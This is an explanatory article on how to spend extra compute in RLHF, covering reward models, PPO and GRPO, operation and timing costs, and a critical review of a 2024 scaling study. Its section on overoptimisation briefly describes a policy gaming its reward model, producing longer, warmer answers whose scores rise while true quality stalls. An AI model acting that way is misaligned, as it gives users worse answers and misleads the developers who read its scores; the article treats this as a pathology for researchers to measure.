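# How to spend extra compute in RLHF: sampling, reward models, data and process supervision

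## What happens in RLHF, and which parts can be made bigger?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. People compare answers, and engineers fit a second model to those comparisons. The second model then scores new answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Developers of large language models now commonly run some version of it after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text from the web.

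The stages after pretraining once used a small share of the total compute. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, at 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. That share has grown quickly since. A team with spare compute can enlarge almost any part of the pipeline, and following one prompt from start to finish shows where those parts are.

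### From a prompt to a reward model

The prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct forerunner. The researchers wrote the prompt to resemble what OpenAI's customers typed. No program can mark an answer to it right or wrong.

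A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a request for five ideas with more requests of the same kind instead of answering. The first stage therefore teaches it to respond. Contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The fine-tuned model is the starting version of the policy, the name for the language model that RLHF trains.

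In the second stage, the supervised model produces several responses to the career prompt, and a labeller ranks them instead of writing their own. (A response is one complete answer, which many papers call a rollout.) Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses at a time. Four ranked responses yield six pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and nine yield 36. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training example.

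The reward model is usually a copy of the supervised language model with its last layer swapped: where the original gives probabilities for the next word, the copy gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which supposes that every item has a hidden strength and that the stronger item usually wins. If the strengths are exponentials of the scores, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

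P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training makes the observed choices as probable as it can, which means minimising

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

The loss is small when the reward model scores the labeller's choice well above the alternative, and large when it reverses the order. Suppose the labeller prefers a practical list of career ideas to a rambling one, and the reward model scores them 1.5 and −0.5. The gap of 2 means a predicted 88 per cent chance of that preference, and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 2.13, and training would correct the gap about seven times as strongly as in the first case.

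The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a single score has no meaning on its own. The scores are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on one group of labellers predicted that group's choices with 72.4 per cent accuracy and other labellers' choices with 69.6 per cent. Everything in the next stage depends on a reward model like these, which gets more than one comparison in four wrong.

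### Sampling, scoring and updating

The third stage needs prompts but no human labels. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts. At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of prompts, the policy samples one or more new responses to each, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The group size, n, is the number of responses sampled per prompt in one step.

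The quantity that training tries to raise is

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from a frozen copy of the model that entered this stage. The drift is measured by KL divergence. For each response the policy writes, we take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is to write it than the frozen copy, then average over the policy's responses. If the policy has become 20 times as likely to write a certain list of career ideas, the logarithm is 3.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which reduces a reward of 1.7 to 1.4. Raising β keeps the policy closer to the frozen copy but leaves it less room to increase its reward.

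The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited set of responses and can give badly wrong scores to text unlike them. Without the penalty, training will produce more of whatever the reward model overrates, such as length or a confident tone. Ouyang and colleagues added the term for this reason. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that the penalty also biases the result and that its setting can materially change the final model's behaviour.

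The algorithm updates the model using each response's advantage, which is the response's score minus the score expected for its prompt. It uses this difference because a reward of 1.1 might be excellent for a hard request and poor for an easy one. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, estimates the expected reward with another large network, the value model, which it trains alongside the policy. PPO also limits how much one batch can change the policy. Once a token (a word or word fragment) has become, say, 20 per cent more likely than it was when the policy generated it, raising its probability further no longer improves PPO's training objective.

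Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps that limit and drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average as the expectation:

advantage of response i = (reward i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Say the policy writes four responses to the career prompt and the reward model scores them 1.7, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean (1.0) | Advantage (divided by 0.5) |
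|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

The update pushes the model strongly towards A and away from D, and has little effect on B and C. (Some code divides by n − 1 inside the standard deviation, which makes all four advantages a little smaller.) It pushes the model slightly away from C, despite C's positive score, because that score is below the group average. If all four scores were identical, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt in that step.

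Dividing by the standard deviation can make noise in the reward model move the policy as much as a real difference in quality. Scores of 1.017, 1.011, 1.009 and 1.003 produce exactly the advantages in the table, even though the gaps between them may be noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but skips the division. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is one of the papers that train with it.

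The choice between PPO and GRPO seems to matter less than the attention it gets in the literature suggests. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du et al., 2024) trained the same 9-billion-parameter policy with each method, using a learned 32-billion-parameter reward model and four responses per prompt. PPO averaged 53.5 across five benchmarks and GRPO averaged 53.6, though the policy trained with GRPO drifted further from its starting point and wrote longer responses.

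### Checkable answers, scored steps and a score that misleads

A reward model can be useful without training the policy. In Best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy's parameters don't change, so all the extra compute is used at inference. Hou and colleagues also use Best-of-N to test reward models, since a better one should pick better answers from the same set of responses.

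Overoptimisation happens when a policy is trained so far against a reward model that the model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. For the career prompt, the lists might keep getting longer and warmer without becoming more helpful. Asking people to judge every stage of a run would be very expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a substitute that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced in 2023, in which a large reward model replaces the human judges and its score, the gold reward, is treated as the true quality. Researchers can then train a policy against another reward model and see when the two scores diverge. How early this happens depends partly on the preference data.

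Some tasks need no learned judge because a program can check the answer. The resulting reward is called verifiable. In Lambert's example, the model must add the primes below 20, and the program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. If one response in a group of four is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Verifiable rewards are harder to game than a reward model's score. Lambert says that this and longer training runs are why many recent reasoning models dropped the KL penalty.

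However, a learned reward model can also score mathematical tasks. Hou and colleagues trained their policies largely on mathematics and code, but the reward came from a model fitted to both preference pairs and answers labelled correct or incorrect. Results on the same benchmark can differ depending on whether a reward model or a checker is used, because a reward model estimates correctness from the text of the response, while a checker compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests.

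Both kinds of reward described so far are outcome supervision, in which the complete response gets one reward. Process supervision also rewards the intermediate steps, using a process reward model that scores each line of reasoning. In GRPO with process supervision, the advantage at a given step is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. People can label the training data for a process reward model by marking each step correct, neutral or incorrect. Labels can also come from more sampling, as in Hou and colleagues' work. The policy restarts from each step many times, and the step's label is the share of restarts that reach the right answer. If seven of eight continuations succeed from step two of a proof but only one of eight from step three, step three probably contains the error.

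Finally, a reward model can give its judgment as text instead of just a number. Such a model, called a generative reward model, is a language model that can reason before it judges. A widely used prompt that Lambert reprints instructs the model to compare two responses and give a short explanation before choosing the better one.

### The parts that can grow

The number of responses a run generates is the group size times the prompts per step times the number of steps, so a team that doubles its sampling budget can double any one of them. In Hou and colleagues' runs, each round covered 1,024 prompts and fed eight updates of 128 prompts each. A group size of 4 gives 4,096 responses a round, and a group size of 16 gives 16,384, with the same number of updates. Every response also needs a score, so a reward model that is larger or writes more text adds compute for each one. Preference data and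 step labels add work while the team builds the reward model, but they don't change the policy's training loop.

| What can grow | What more of it means | A published setting |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | More responses to the same prompt in a step | 1 to 16, Hou and colleagues |
| Prompts per step | More different prompts behind each update | 128, Hou and colleagues |
| Number of steps | A longer run | Four weeks on 200 processors for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, Lambert |
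| Reward-model size | More parameters in the judge | 6 billion, for policies of up to 175 billion, Ouyang and colleagues |
| Reward-model reasoning | More text before each verdict | A short explanation, then the verdict, Lambert |
| Preference data | More prompts, or more ranked responses to each | 33,000 prompts with 4 to 9 responses, Ouyang and colleagues |
| Policy prompts | A larger or more varied pool to train on | 31,000, Ouyang and colleagues; over 200,000, Hou and colleagues |
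| Step-level labels | Judgements of the reasoning as well as the result | Automatic labels for mathematics only, Hou and colleagues |

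## What does each kind of extra compute cost?

The simplest way to compare the parts of a training run is to count the arithmetic operations each one needs. A model processes a token mainly by multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the results, so each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token for a forward pass, which turns input into output. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the parameters should change. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because it computes gradients for both the parameters and the inputs of each layer. Training on a token thus takes about 6N operations.

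*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formulas, which include a term for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others. This term grows with the length of the text. In a typical model with a hidden width of 4,096, it adds about 2 per cent to the 2N estimate at 1,000 tokens and about a third at 16,000, so the estimate is good for ordinary chat responses but too low for long chains of reasoning.

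### The operations behind one response

The table gives the number of operations in each of the four phases that a 1,000-token response goes through when a 9-billion-parameter policy is trained with GRPO, which uses no value model. The reference model is the frozen copy of the policy used to compute the KL penalty. The counts leave out the prompt, which adds a little to every phase.

| Phase | Operations per token | With a 9B reward model (trillions) | With a 32B reward model (trillions) |
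|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2 × 9 billion | 18 | 18 |
| Reward scoring | 2 × reward-model size | 18 | 64 |
| Reference-model scoring | 2 × 9 billion | 18 | 18 |
| Policy update | 6 × 9 billion | 54 | 54 |
| Total | | 108 | 154 |

Making the reward model three and a half times as large raises total compute from 1.08 × 10^14 to 1.54 × 10^14 operations. This is an increase of only 43 per cent because the change affects only one phase. The increase also depends on the policy's size. With a 70-billion-parameter policy, the same change would add only about 6 per cent.

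Doubling the group size doubles the total compute, because every extra response goes through all four phases. With the 9B reward model, a step with 128 prompts takes about 5.5 × 10^16 operations at four responses per prompt and 1.1 × 10^17 at eight. For the same total as eight responses, a team could keep the group size at four and use a reward model with 63 billion parameters.

Some choices that look like technical details add as much compute as the deliberate upgrades. If PPO's value model is as large as the policy, it adds 18 trillion operations for scoring and 54 trillion for its own training, together more than the switch to a 32B reward model adds. Making four training passes over each batch instead of one raises the update's compute from 54 to 216 trillion operations. Dropping the KL penalty removes the reference model and saves a sixth of the original total.

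### Why time follows a different pattern

Teams usually pay for processors by the hour, and an operation can take much longer in one phase than in another. The policy generates a response one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory. A 9B model occupies 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the GPU reads 18 gigabytes 1,000 times to generate a 1,000-token response. A reward model that outputs a single number processes all the tokens of a finished response together, so the GPU reads its parameters only once. The policy update also processes all the tokens of a finished response together.

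When a GPU generates many responses at once, they share each read of the model's parameters. But the GPU must also read a separate key-value cache for each response, which stores intermediate results for the tokens so far. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies reading the parameters and caches as the main limit on generation speed.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show the effect clearly with timings in *RollPacker*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 32 GPUs, using 128 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Two of the three tasks had verifiable rewards, and the third used a 7-billion-parameter language model as the judge.

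| Source of the reward | Generation | Reward scoring | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that check mathematical answers | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Tests that run code | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| A 7B language model as judge | 71% | 7% | 22% |

The update needs three times as many operations as generation, but in these runs it took about a third as long. An operation therefore took roughly ten times as long during generation as during the update. In the third run, doubling scoring time would lengthen a step by 7 per cent, while doubling generation time would lengthen it by 71 per cent.

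Generation is also the largest phase in other measurements, but its share ranges from half to nearly all of the time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *RLHFSpec* that generation takes more than 68.4 per cent of the time in RLHF with a learned reward model, a reference model and a value model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks down a PPO step for a 70B policy into 30 to 45 seconds for generating 512-token responses, 5 to 8 for reward scoring, 4 to 6 for the reference model and 8 to 12 for the update.

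Much of the spread in generation's share of the time comes from response length. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 91 per cent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 per cent for a code model when responses could run to 16,000 tokens. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95 per cent. At the low end, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49 per cent for a 32B policy, using prompt and response lengths matched to real traffic on a commercial service, where answers are fairly short. When they lengthened the responses to imitate extended reasoning, the share rose to 58 per cent. A team should therefore time its own steps before relying on published percentages.

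Uneven response lengths slow generation further, because most systems wait for every response in the batch to finish before updating the model. In the runs that Gao and colleagues timed, three quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the limit of 16,000. GPUs that finish their share early have to wait, and in one step described in *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76 per cent of the generation phase.

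Because of this idle capacity, doubling the group size doubles the arithmetic but need not double the time. Wang and colleagues compared two generation servers late in a step. One was working on 24 responses and produced 1,453 tokens a second, while the other had a single response left and produced 103. When they moved five responses from the first server to the second, the second sped up to 765 tokens a second and the first barely slowed. Extra responses add little time while they fill idle capacity like this. Once the GPUs are busy throughout the step, more responses take proportionally longer. A larger group is also more likely to include a very long response, which holds up all the others.

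### When scoring becomes the slow part

A generative reward model lacks the main advantage of a scalar one because it has to produce its verdict token by token. If a 9B judge in the worked example processes the 1,000-token response and then writes 500 tokens of reasoning, the reasoning adds only 9 trillion operations, or 8 per cent of the total, but also 500 sequential steps.

The reward model needs memory as well. *G-Core* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system at Tencent in which the policy and a generative reward model can take turns on the same GPUs. Moving a 32B model on or off the GPUs takes 30 to 60 seconds, which is a small delay if it happens once in a long step. The delays add up when the training method discards prompts whose responses all score too high or too low and samples replacements, because each new round needs another swap. For such methods, the system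 instead gives each model its own share of the GPUs and adjusts the shares as response lengths change.

Scoring in parallel can keep much of a judge's work from adding to training time. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two learned judges in otherwise identical runs with a 4B policy. One was an 8B model that wrote its verdicts, and the other was a 1.7B model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the verdict from the model's internal activations without the model writing anything. The larger judge used 24.98 hours of judging time and the smaller one 2.33, a ratio of 10.7. Size alone would explain a ratio of just under five. The whole run took only 1.26 times as long with the larger judge, about 11.2 hours against 8.9, because many judging calls ran at once and the other phases took the same time as before. *RRC* (2026) reports a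 similar increase within generative judging, where a more compute-intensive way of turning the judge's comparisons into rewards lengthened training from 10.5 to 13.2 hours.

Rubrics can reverse the usual order of compute use by making scoring the largest part of a training step. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as whether a medical answer mentions a particular side effect, and the judge considers each criterion separately. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) describes a medical training run with 64 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and an average of 11.5 criteria per response, or 5,888 calls to the judge per step. The policy had 7 billion parameters and the judge 32 billion. Scoring took about 60 seconds of each 115-second step, compared with 40 for generation and 15 for the update. A 32B judge that processes a 1,000-token response 11.5 times needs about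 740 trillion operations, nearly seven times the total in the worked example, unless the software reuses computation for the text the calls share.

The same paper reports two ways to shorten the step. The first is to use a judge with 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active for any one token. This cut scoring from 60 seconds to 18, though the resulting policy scored lower. (For models of this kind, N in the cost formula is the number of active parameters.) The second is to score each response as soon as it is complete, while the policy is still generating others. The step then lasts as long as the slower of generation and scoring, plus the update. That comes to 75 seconds with the original judge and 55 with the faster one. Overlapping the phases shortens the step without reducing the total computation, and the judge in this run occupied a separate machine with eight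 GPUs.

Verifiable rewards can also be slow to compute. Checking a mathematical answer is almost instant, but running a program's tests takes time that the operation count leaves out. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained on batches of 128 coding problems with eight responses each, using eight NVIDIA DGX H100 machines. Verification took 1,172.4 seconds per batch, which fell to 416.2 seconds when the checks ran asynchronously, so that they no longer held up other work. For repairs to larger software projects, where each test needs its own isolated software environment, the reward measured how closely the model's repair resembled one written by a person, without running the code. This is easier to compute but doesn't directly test whether the repair works.

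### Costs that a team pays once

All the compute described so far is spent at every step. Preference labeling and reward model training happen once, and a team can use the results in several runs. Training a 9B reward model on a pair of 1,000-token responses takes 6 × 9 billion × 2,000 operations, or 108 trillion, the same as one response takes during policy training in the worked example. One pass over 100,000 pairs therefore takes as much compute as about 195 steps with 128 prompts and four responses to each. Sampling the responses for those pairs from the 9B policy would add a third. A larger reward model takes more compute to train and more to run on every response. Automatic step labels also need to be generated only once, but they take a lot of compute because the policy must generate many continuations.

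Labels can cost far more than computing, particularly when they need experts. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that policy staff at Meta label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Each round of corrections adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the labelling cost at least tenfold, so the price per label does not fall with volume. These reviewers judge whether content breaks a detailed policy, and a simple comparison of two chat responses should need less training and review.

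Labels from a language model cost very little. *Small Language Models as Judges* used 3,766 labels from GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43 in total, or roughly 15 labels for a cent, to fit the probe that scored the whole run. Each label covers one criterion for one response, so it involves less work than an expert's decision about a whole case.

Even at that price, it matters whether a team buys labels once or at every step. If GPT-4o had answered the 5,888 rubric questions in each step of the medical run at the same price per label, judging would have cost about $3.80 per step. The run made five passes over 4,500 prompts, or about 350 steps, so the total would have been around $1,300.

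## What order of spending did the first broad study of RLHF scaling recommend?

To choose between upgrades, a team needs to know what each one costs and how much it improves the policy. Hou and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, published the first broad comparison in December 2024. They trained more than 20 models with learned reward models, varying the group size, the reward model, the data and the size of the policy. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model that improved with more reinforcement learning, but had not disclosed its method. Hou and colleagues asked whether ordinary RLHF would improve in the same way. They concluded that it did not, because most gains came early, later gains were smaller, and extra compute helped less than it does in pretraining.

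They still offered a recipe for teams with compute to spare. It starts from one response per prompt and lists the upgrades in order:

1. Sample about four or eight responses per prompt, and use a larger reward model.
2. Collect as much varied data as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.
3. If using process supervision, produce step labels for every task the policy should improve on.

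The recipe puts sampling and reward-model size together without ranking them. The paper's scores suggest a ranking once the costs are added.

### The models and the tests

The main policy was GLM4-9B, an open model from Zhipu's GLM series, which the team first fine-tuned on example answers. They trained two reward models, with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters, on the same data: about 40 per cent open-ended chat, 30 per cent mathematics and 30 per cent code. On preference pairs, the reward models minimised the Bradley–Terry loss. On answers labelled right or wrong, they learned to predict the label, with

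loss = −[y log R + (1 − y) log(1 − R)],

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and R is the predicted probability that the answer is correct. A correct solution with a predicted probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and one with a predicted probability of 0.2 gives 1.61.

The team trained policies using PPO with group sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and using GRPO with group sizes of 4 and 16 for comparison. GRPO was less stable, so they multiplied every negative normalised reward by a constant below 1. A negative reward then changed the policy less than a positive reward of the same original size. To study policy size, they trained policies of up to 200 billion parameters, using reward models of 32 billion and 200 billion parameters.

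Five benchmarks had definite answers: MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and MMLU (general knowledge). A sixth, AlignBench, tests open-ended requests in Chinese. The team removed AlignBench's mathematics and Chinese reasoning questions to focus on general preferences.

### More responses or a larger reward model?

Before RLHF, the policy averaged 50.7 on the five benchmarks with definite answers. The table shows its average after training. The last column shows each setup's compute relative to the smallest, which is set to 1, using the earlier operation counts for GRPO with 1,000-token responses.

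| Reward model | Group size | Average with GRPO | Average with PPO | Relative compute per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 52.0 | 52.3 | 1 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.6 | 53.5 | 1.4 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.1 | 53.0 | 4 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.9 | 53.6 | 5.7 |

With GRPO, the larger reward model added 1.6 points for 43 per cent more compute. Increasing the group size from 4 to 16 added 1.1 points for 300 per cent more. The larger reward model therefore gave about ten times as much improvement per unit of extra compute. With the 32B reward model, quadrupling the number of responses added only 0.3 points under GRPO and 0.1 under PPO.

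These figures leave out the compute needed to train the larger reward model, and including it narrows the gap. Suppose a team trains the reward model on 100,000 pairs and then runs the policy on 200,000 prompts with four responses each. A 32B reward model takes about 2.8 × 10^19 more operations to train than a 9B one, and 3.7 × 10^19 more to score the responses. Increasing the group size to 16 responses instead would take about 2.6 × 10^20 more operations, four times the extra compute for the larger reward model. Hou and colleagues call both upgrades, the larger reward model and the larger group, cost-effective, but they don't give a compute count for either.

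The ranking applies once a team samples about four responses. In the PPO experiments, the biggest improvements usually came between one and four responses, and progress slowed between eight and sixteen, especially on MATH and LiveCodeBench. The 32B reward model gave a consistent advantage on reasoning tasks only with more than two responses. A team following these results would move from one response to four, then enlarge the reward model before considering eight or more responses.

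The differences are small, however, and one benchmark accounts for much of the GRPO result. With four responses and the 9B reward model, GRPO left the LiveCodeBench score unchanged at 21.0. With the 32B model, the score rose to 24.3, which accounts for about 40 per cent of the gain in the overall average. PPO reached 24.0 there with the 9B reward model, so the low GRPO score may be partly chance. The larger reward model improved the overall average by 1.2 points with PPO, compared with 1.6 with GRPO.

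The paper's table has no error margins. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model that solves half of a 164-question test. The same formula gives 2.2 points for 500 questions. Averaging five benchmarks and comparing two models on the same questions both reduce the error, but a gap of a few tenths of a point is still little evidence of a real difference.

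Randomness in the answers can also change a score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across repeated runs of nine models on small mathematics tests with different random seeds. Hou and colleagues avoided most of this variation by always taking the policy's most probable next token. Scores can still vary between training runs, because the same settings can produce a better or worse policy.

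The direction of the effects is more convincing than their size. The 32B reward model won all four matched comparisons in the table, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Sampling sixteen responses also beat sampling four in all four of its matched comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. But the reward model comparisons all use the same two models, so if the 9B model happened to be poor for its size, it would have lowered the scores in every one.

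### What the sampling experiment held constant

Hou and colleagues kept the prompts per update and the number of updates fixed, so raising the group size from 4 to 16 quadrupled both each update's batch and the compute for the whole run. The early plateau therefore shows that adding responses soon brings little benefit when nothing else changes, but not how a team should divide a fixed number of responses.

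Sampling more responses per prompt also increased both the group size and the batch size. The training reward rose faster with more responses, which could have happened because a larger group gives a better estimate of each prompt's expected reward, or because a larger batch makes the update less noisy whatever the group size. Hou and colleagues mention both explanations but don't separate them.

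*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) makes the comparison that would settle how to allocate compute. It fixes the total number of responses and varies the prompts per step, the responses per prompt (the group size) and the number of steps. A run with 128 prompts per step, four responses each and 400 steps generates 204,800 responses. To use a group size of 16 on the same budget, a team could cut the prompts per step to 32 or the steps to 100. The 2024 design would leave both unchanged, and the total would rise to 819,200.

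### Where more compute stopped helping

On AlignBench, the score fell markedly at 16 responses, and the 9B reward model clearly beat the 32B one. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have fitted noise in the preference data. This is plausible because human labellers often disagree, but Hou and colleagues did not test it, for example by repeating the experiment with cleaner labels.

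The AlignBench result deserves more weight than one benchmark in six would normally get, because AlignBench is the only one of the six that tests open-ended requests, the kind of task researchers developed RLHF for. The averages in the table leave it out, so the evidence for the first step of the recipe is mainly about reasoning.

Later experiments suggest that there is no general rule against large reward models for chat. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues tested reward models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and got their best results on ArenaHard, another benchmark of open-ended requests, with the largest. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that larger judges also helped in creative writing, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

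General knowledge also declined in some runs, a kind of loss researchers call an alignment tax. With PPO and the 32B reward model, the MMLU score fell from 71.4 before training to 70.4 with four responses and 69.4 with sixteen. GRPO avoided this loss with the same reward model, scoring 72.0 with four responses and 71.4 with sixteen.

Longer training was limited in a different way. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for the policy, enough for about 1,560 updates at 128 prompts each, and measured performance during training. The reward-model score kept rising, but results on tasks such as MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly and then almost stopped improving, which resembles the early part of overoptimisation.

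The advice to use a moderate number of policy prompts is based on this plateau. The advice also calls for good prompts, but the plateau is weaker evidence for that, because the team did not compare better prompts with worse ones. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that performance fell when the share of newly collected prompts used for training rose from 10 per cent to 20 or 50 per cent, which gives some support for being selective.

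### Do larger policies really gain less?

Larger policies gained less from RLHF, which is perhaps the most discouraging result. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 per cent for a 9B policy to 1.9 per cent for a 200B one. These appear to be percentage points, since the scores for the 9B policy imply gains of 4.1 to 4.8 points. Hou and colleagues call the trend inverse scaling, meaning that a larger model does worse by some measure, in this case the gain from RLHF.

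Larger policies usually start with higher scores, which leaves less room for improvement. The 9B policy averaged about 32 on the three benchmarks, so a gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5 per cent of its errors. For a gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share of a 200B policy's errors, that policy would have had to start at 71, a very high score at the time. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, scored 76.6 on a 500-problem version of MATH and 53.6 on GPQA, an average of 65 even before adding a hard programming test. So a higher starting point probably explains only part of the decline.

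Experiments with verifiable rewards found a different pattern. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters with GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the share of held-out problems that each model got wrong, L, as compute, C, increased, and fitted

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀ / N).

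Here N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is the speed of learning. If k is 0.1, ten times as much compute cuts the error rate by about 21 per cent. The constant K is the highest possible learning speed, and a model with N₀ parameters learns at half that speed. In the fitted results, k rose with model size, but more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters.

Larger models learned faster from a given increase in compute, although the advantage began to level off. At low compute budgets, however, the 32B model outperformed the 72B one because it could take more training steps with the same number of operations. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

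Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) also found large gains for larger policies in *T1*, which has the same first author as the scaling study. They used a reward based on whether the final answer was correct. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the score of a GLM policy with 9 billion parameters by 5.1 points. Qwen policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters gained 20.2 and 25.7 points. Differences between the GLM and Qwen families could explain some of the increase in gains from 9 billion to 14 billion parameters, but not the increase from 14 billion to 32 billion.

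The conflict likely arose because the learned reward model held back the larger policies. A policy that already writes good answers makes subtler mistakes, and it can learn little from a reward model that misses them. A checker's accuracy depends much less on how good the policy is. Hou and colleagues also suspect that inaccurate reward models are the cause. But gains shrank even when they used a 200B reward model, so making it larger may not be enough.

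### Which data should the reward model learn from?

For the recipe's second step, Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 math questions. In one series, they used all the questions and sampled 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions from one eighth of the set to all of it. They tested each reward model with Best-of-4 and Best-of-64 on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

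The two series can be compared at equal size, since 5 solutions to each of 11,000 questions and 40 solutions to each of 1,375 questions both make 55,000 examples. The reward model trained on more questions consistently did better, and its advantage was larger in Best-of-64. Adding solutions also helped, but the improvement from adding questions was close to linear over the range tested. For a fixed number of examples, the results support finding new questions first and sampling more solutions afterwards.

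The experiment covers only part of what the recipe recommends. It used only mathematical questions, for which a known final answer was enough to label each solution. Preference data for chat involves human judgement, so a wider range of prompts might also introduce more kinds of disagreement. Hou and colleagues also did not train policies against each of these reward models to see whether the better data improved the policy too.

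That missing step matters because an improvement measured by Best-of-N may shrink considerably in training. In another experiment, they compared Best-of-N with PPO using N responses per prompt, averaging results on MATH, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and GSM8K. Best-of-N improved much more as N increased. The reward model could pick out good responses from a large sample, but PPO only partly taught the policy to write them.

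### Step labels for every task

The study's process reward models learned from automatic step labels only in mathematics. On code and preference data, they learned from labels for the complete response, as an ordinary reward model does. The experiment therefore shows how step labels affect results in mathematics and whether any benefit carries over to the other two tasks.

On MATH-500, the process reward models beat the outcome reward models in Best-of-64 at both 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. The 9B process model did better than the 9B outcome model on LiveCodeBench but worse on GPQA, and the 32B models showed the reverse. When the researchers used the reward models to choose among responses from Llama 3 8B, which is from a different model family, the process models generally kept their advantage in mathematics, but the 9B process model again did poorly on GPQA.

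Labeling every target task is a sensible recommendation given these results, but Hou and colleagues had not managed to do it. They write that they had found no effective way to produce process supervision across tasks. They trained their policies with only outcome reward models because of the poor transfer. Their evidence for process supervision comes entirely from choosing among finished responses, where gains are larger than in training.

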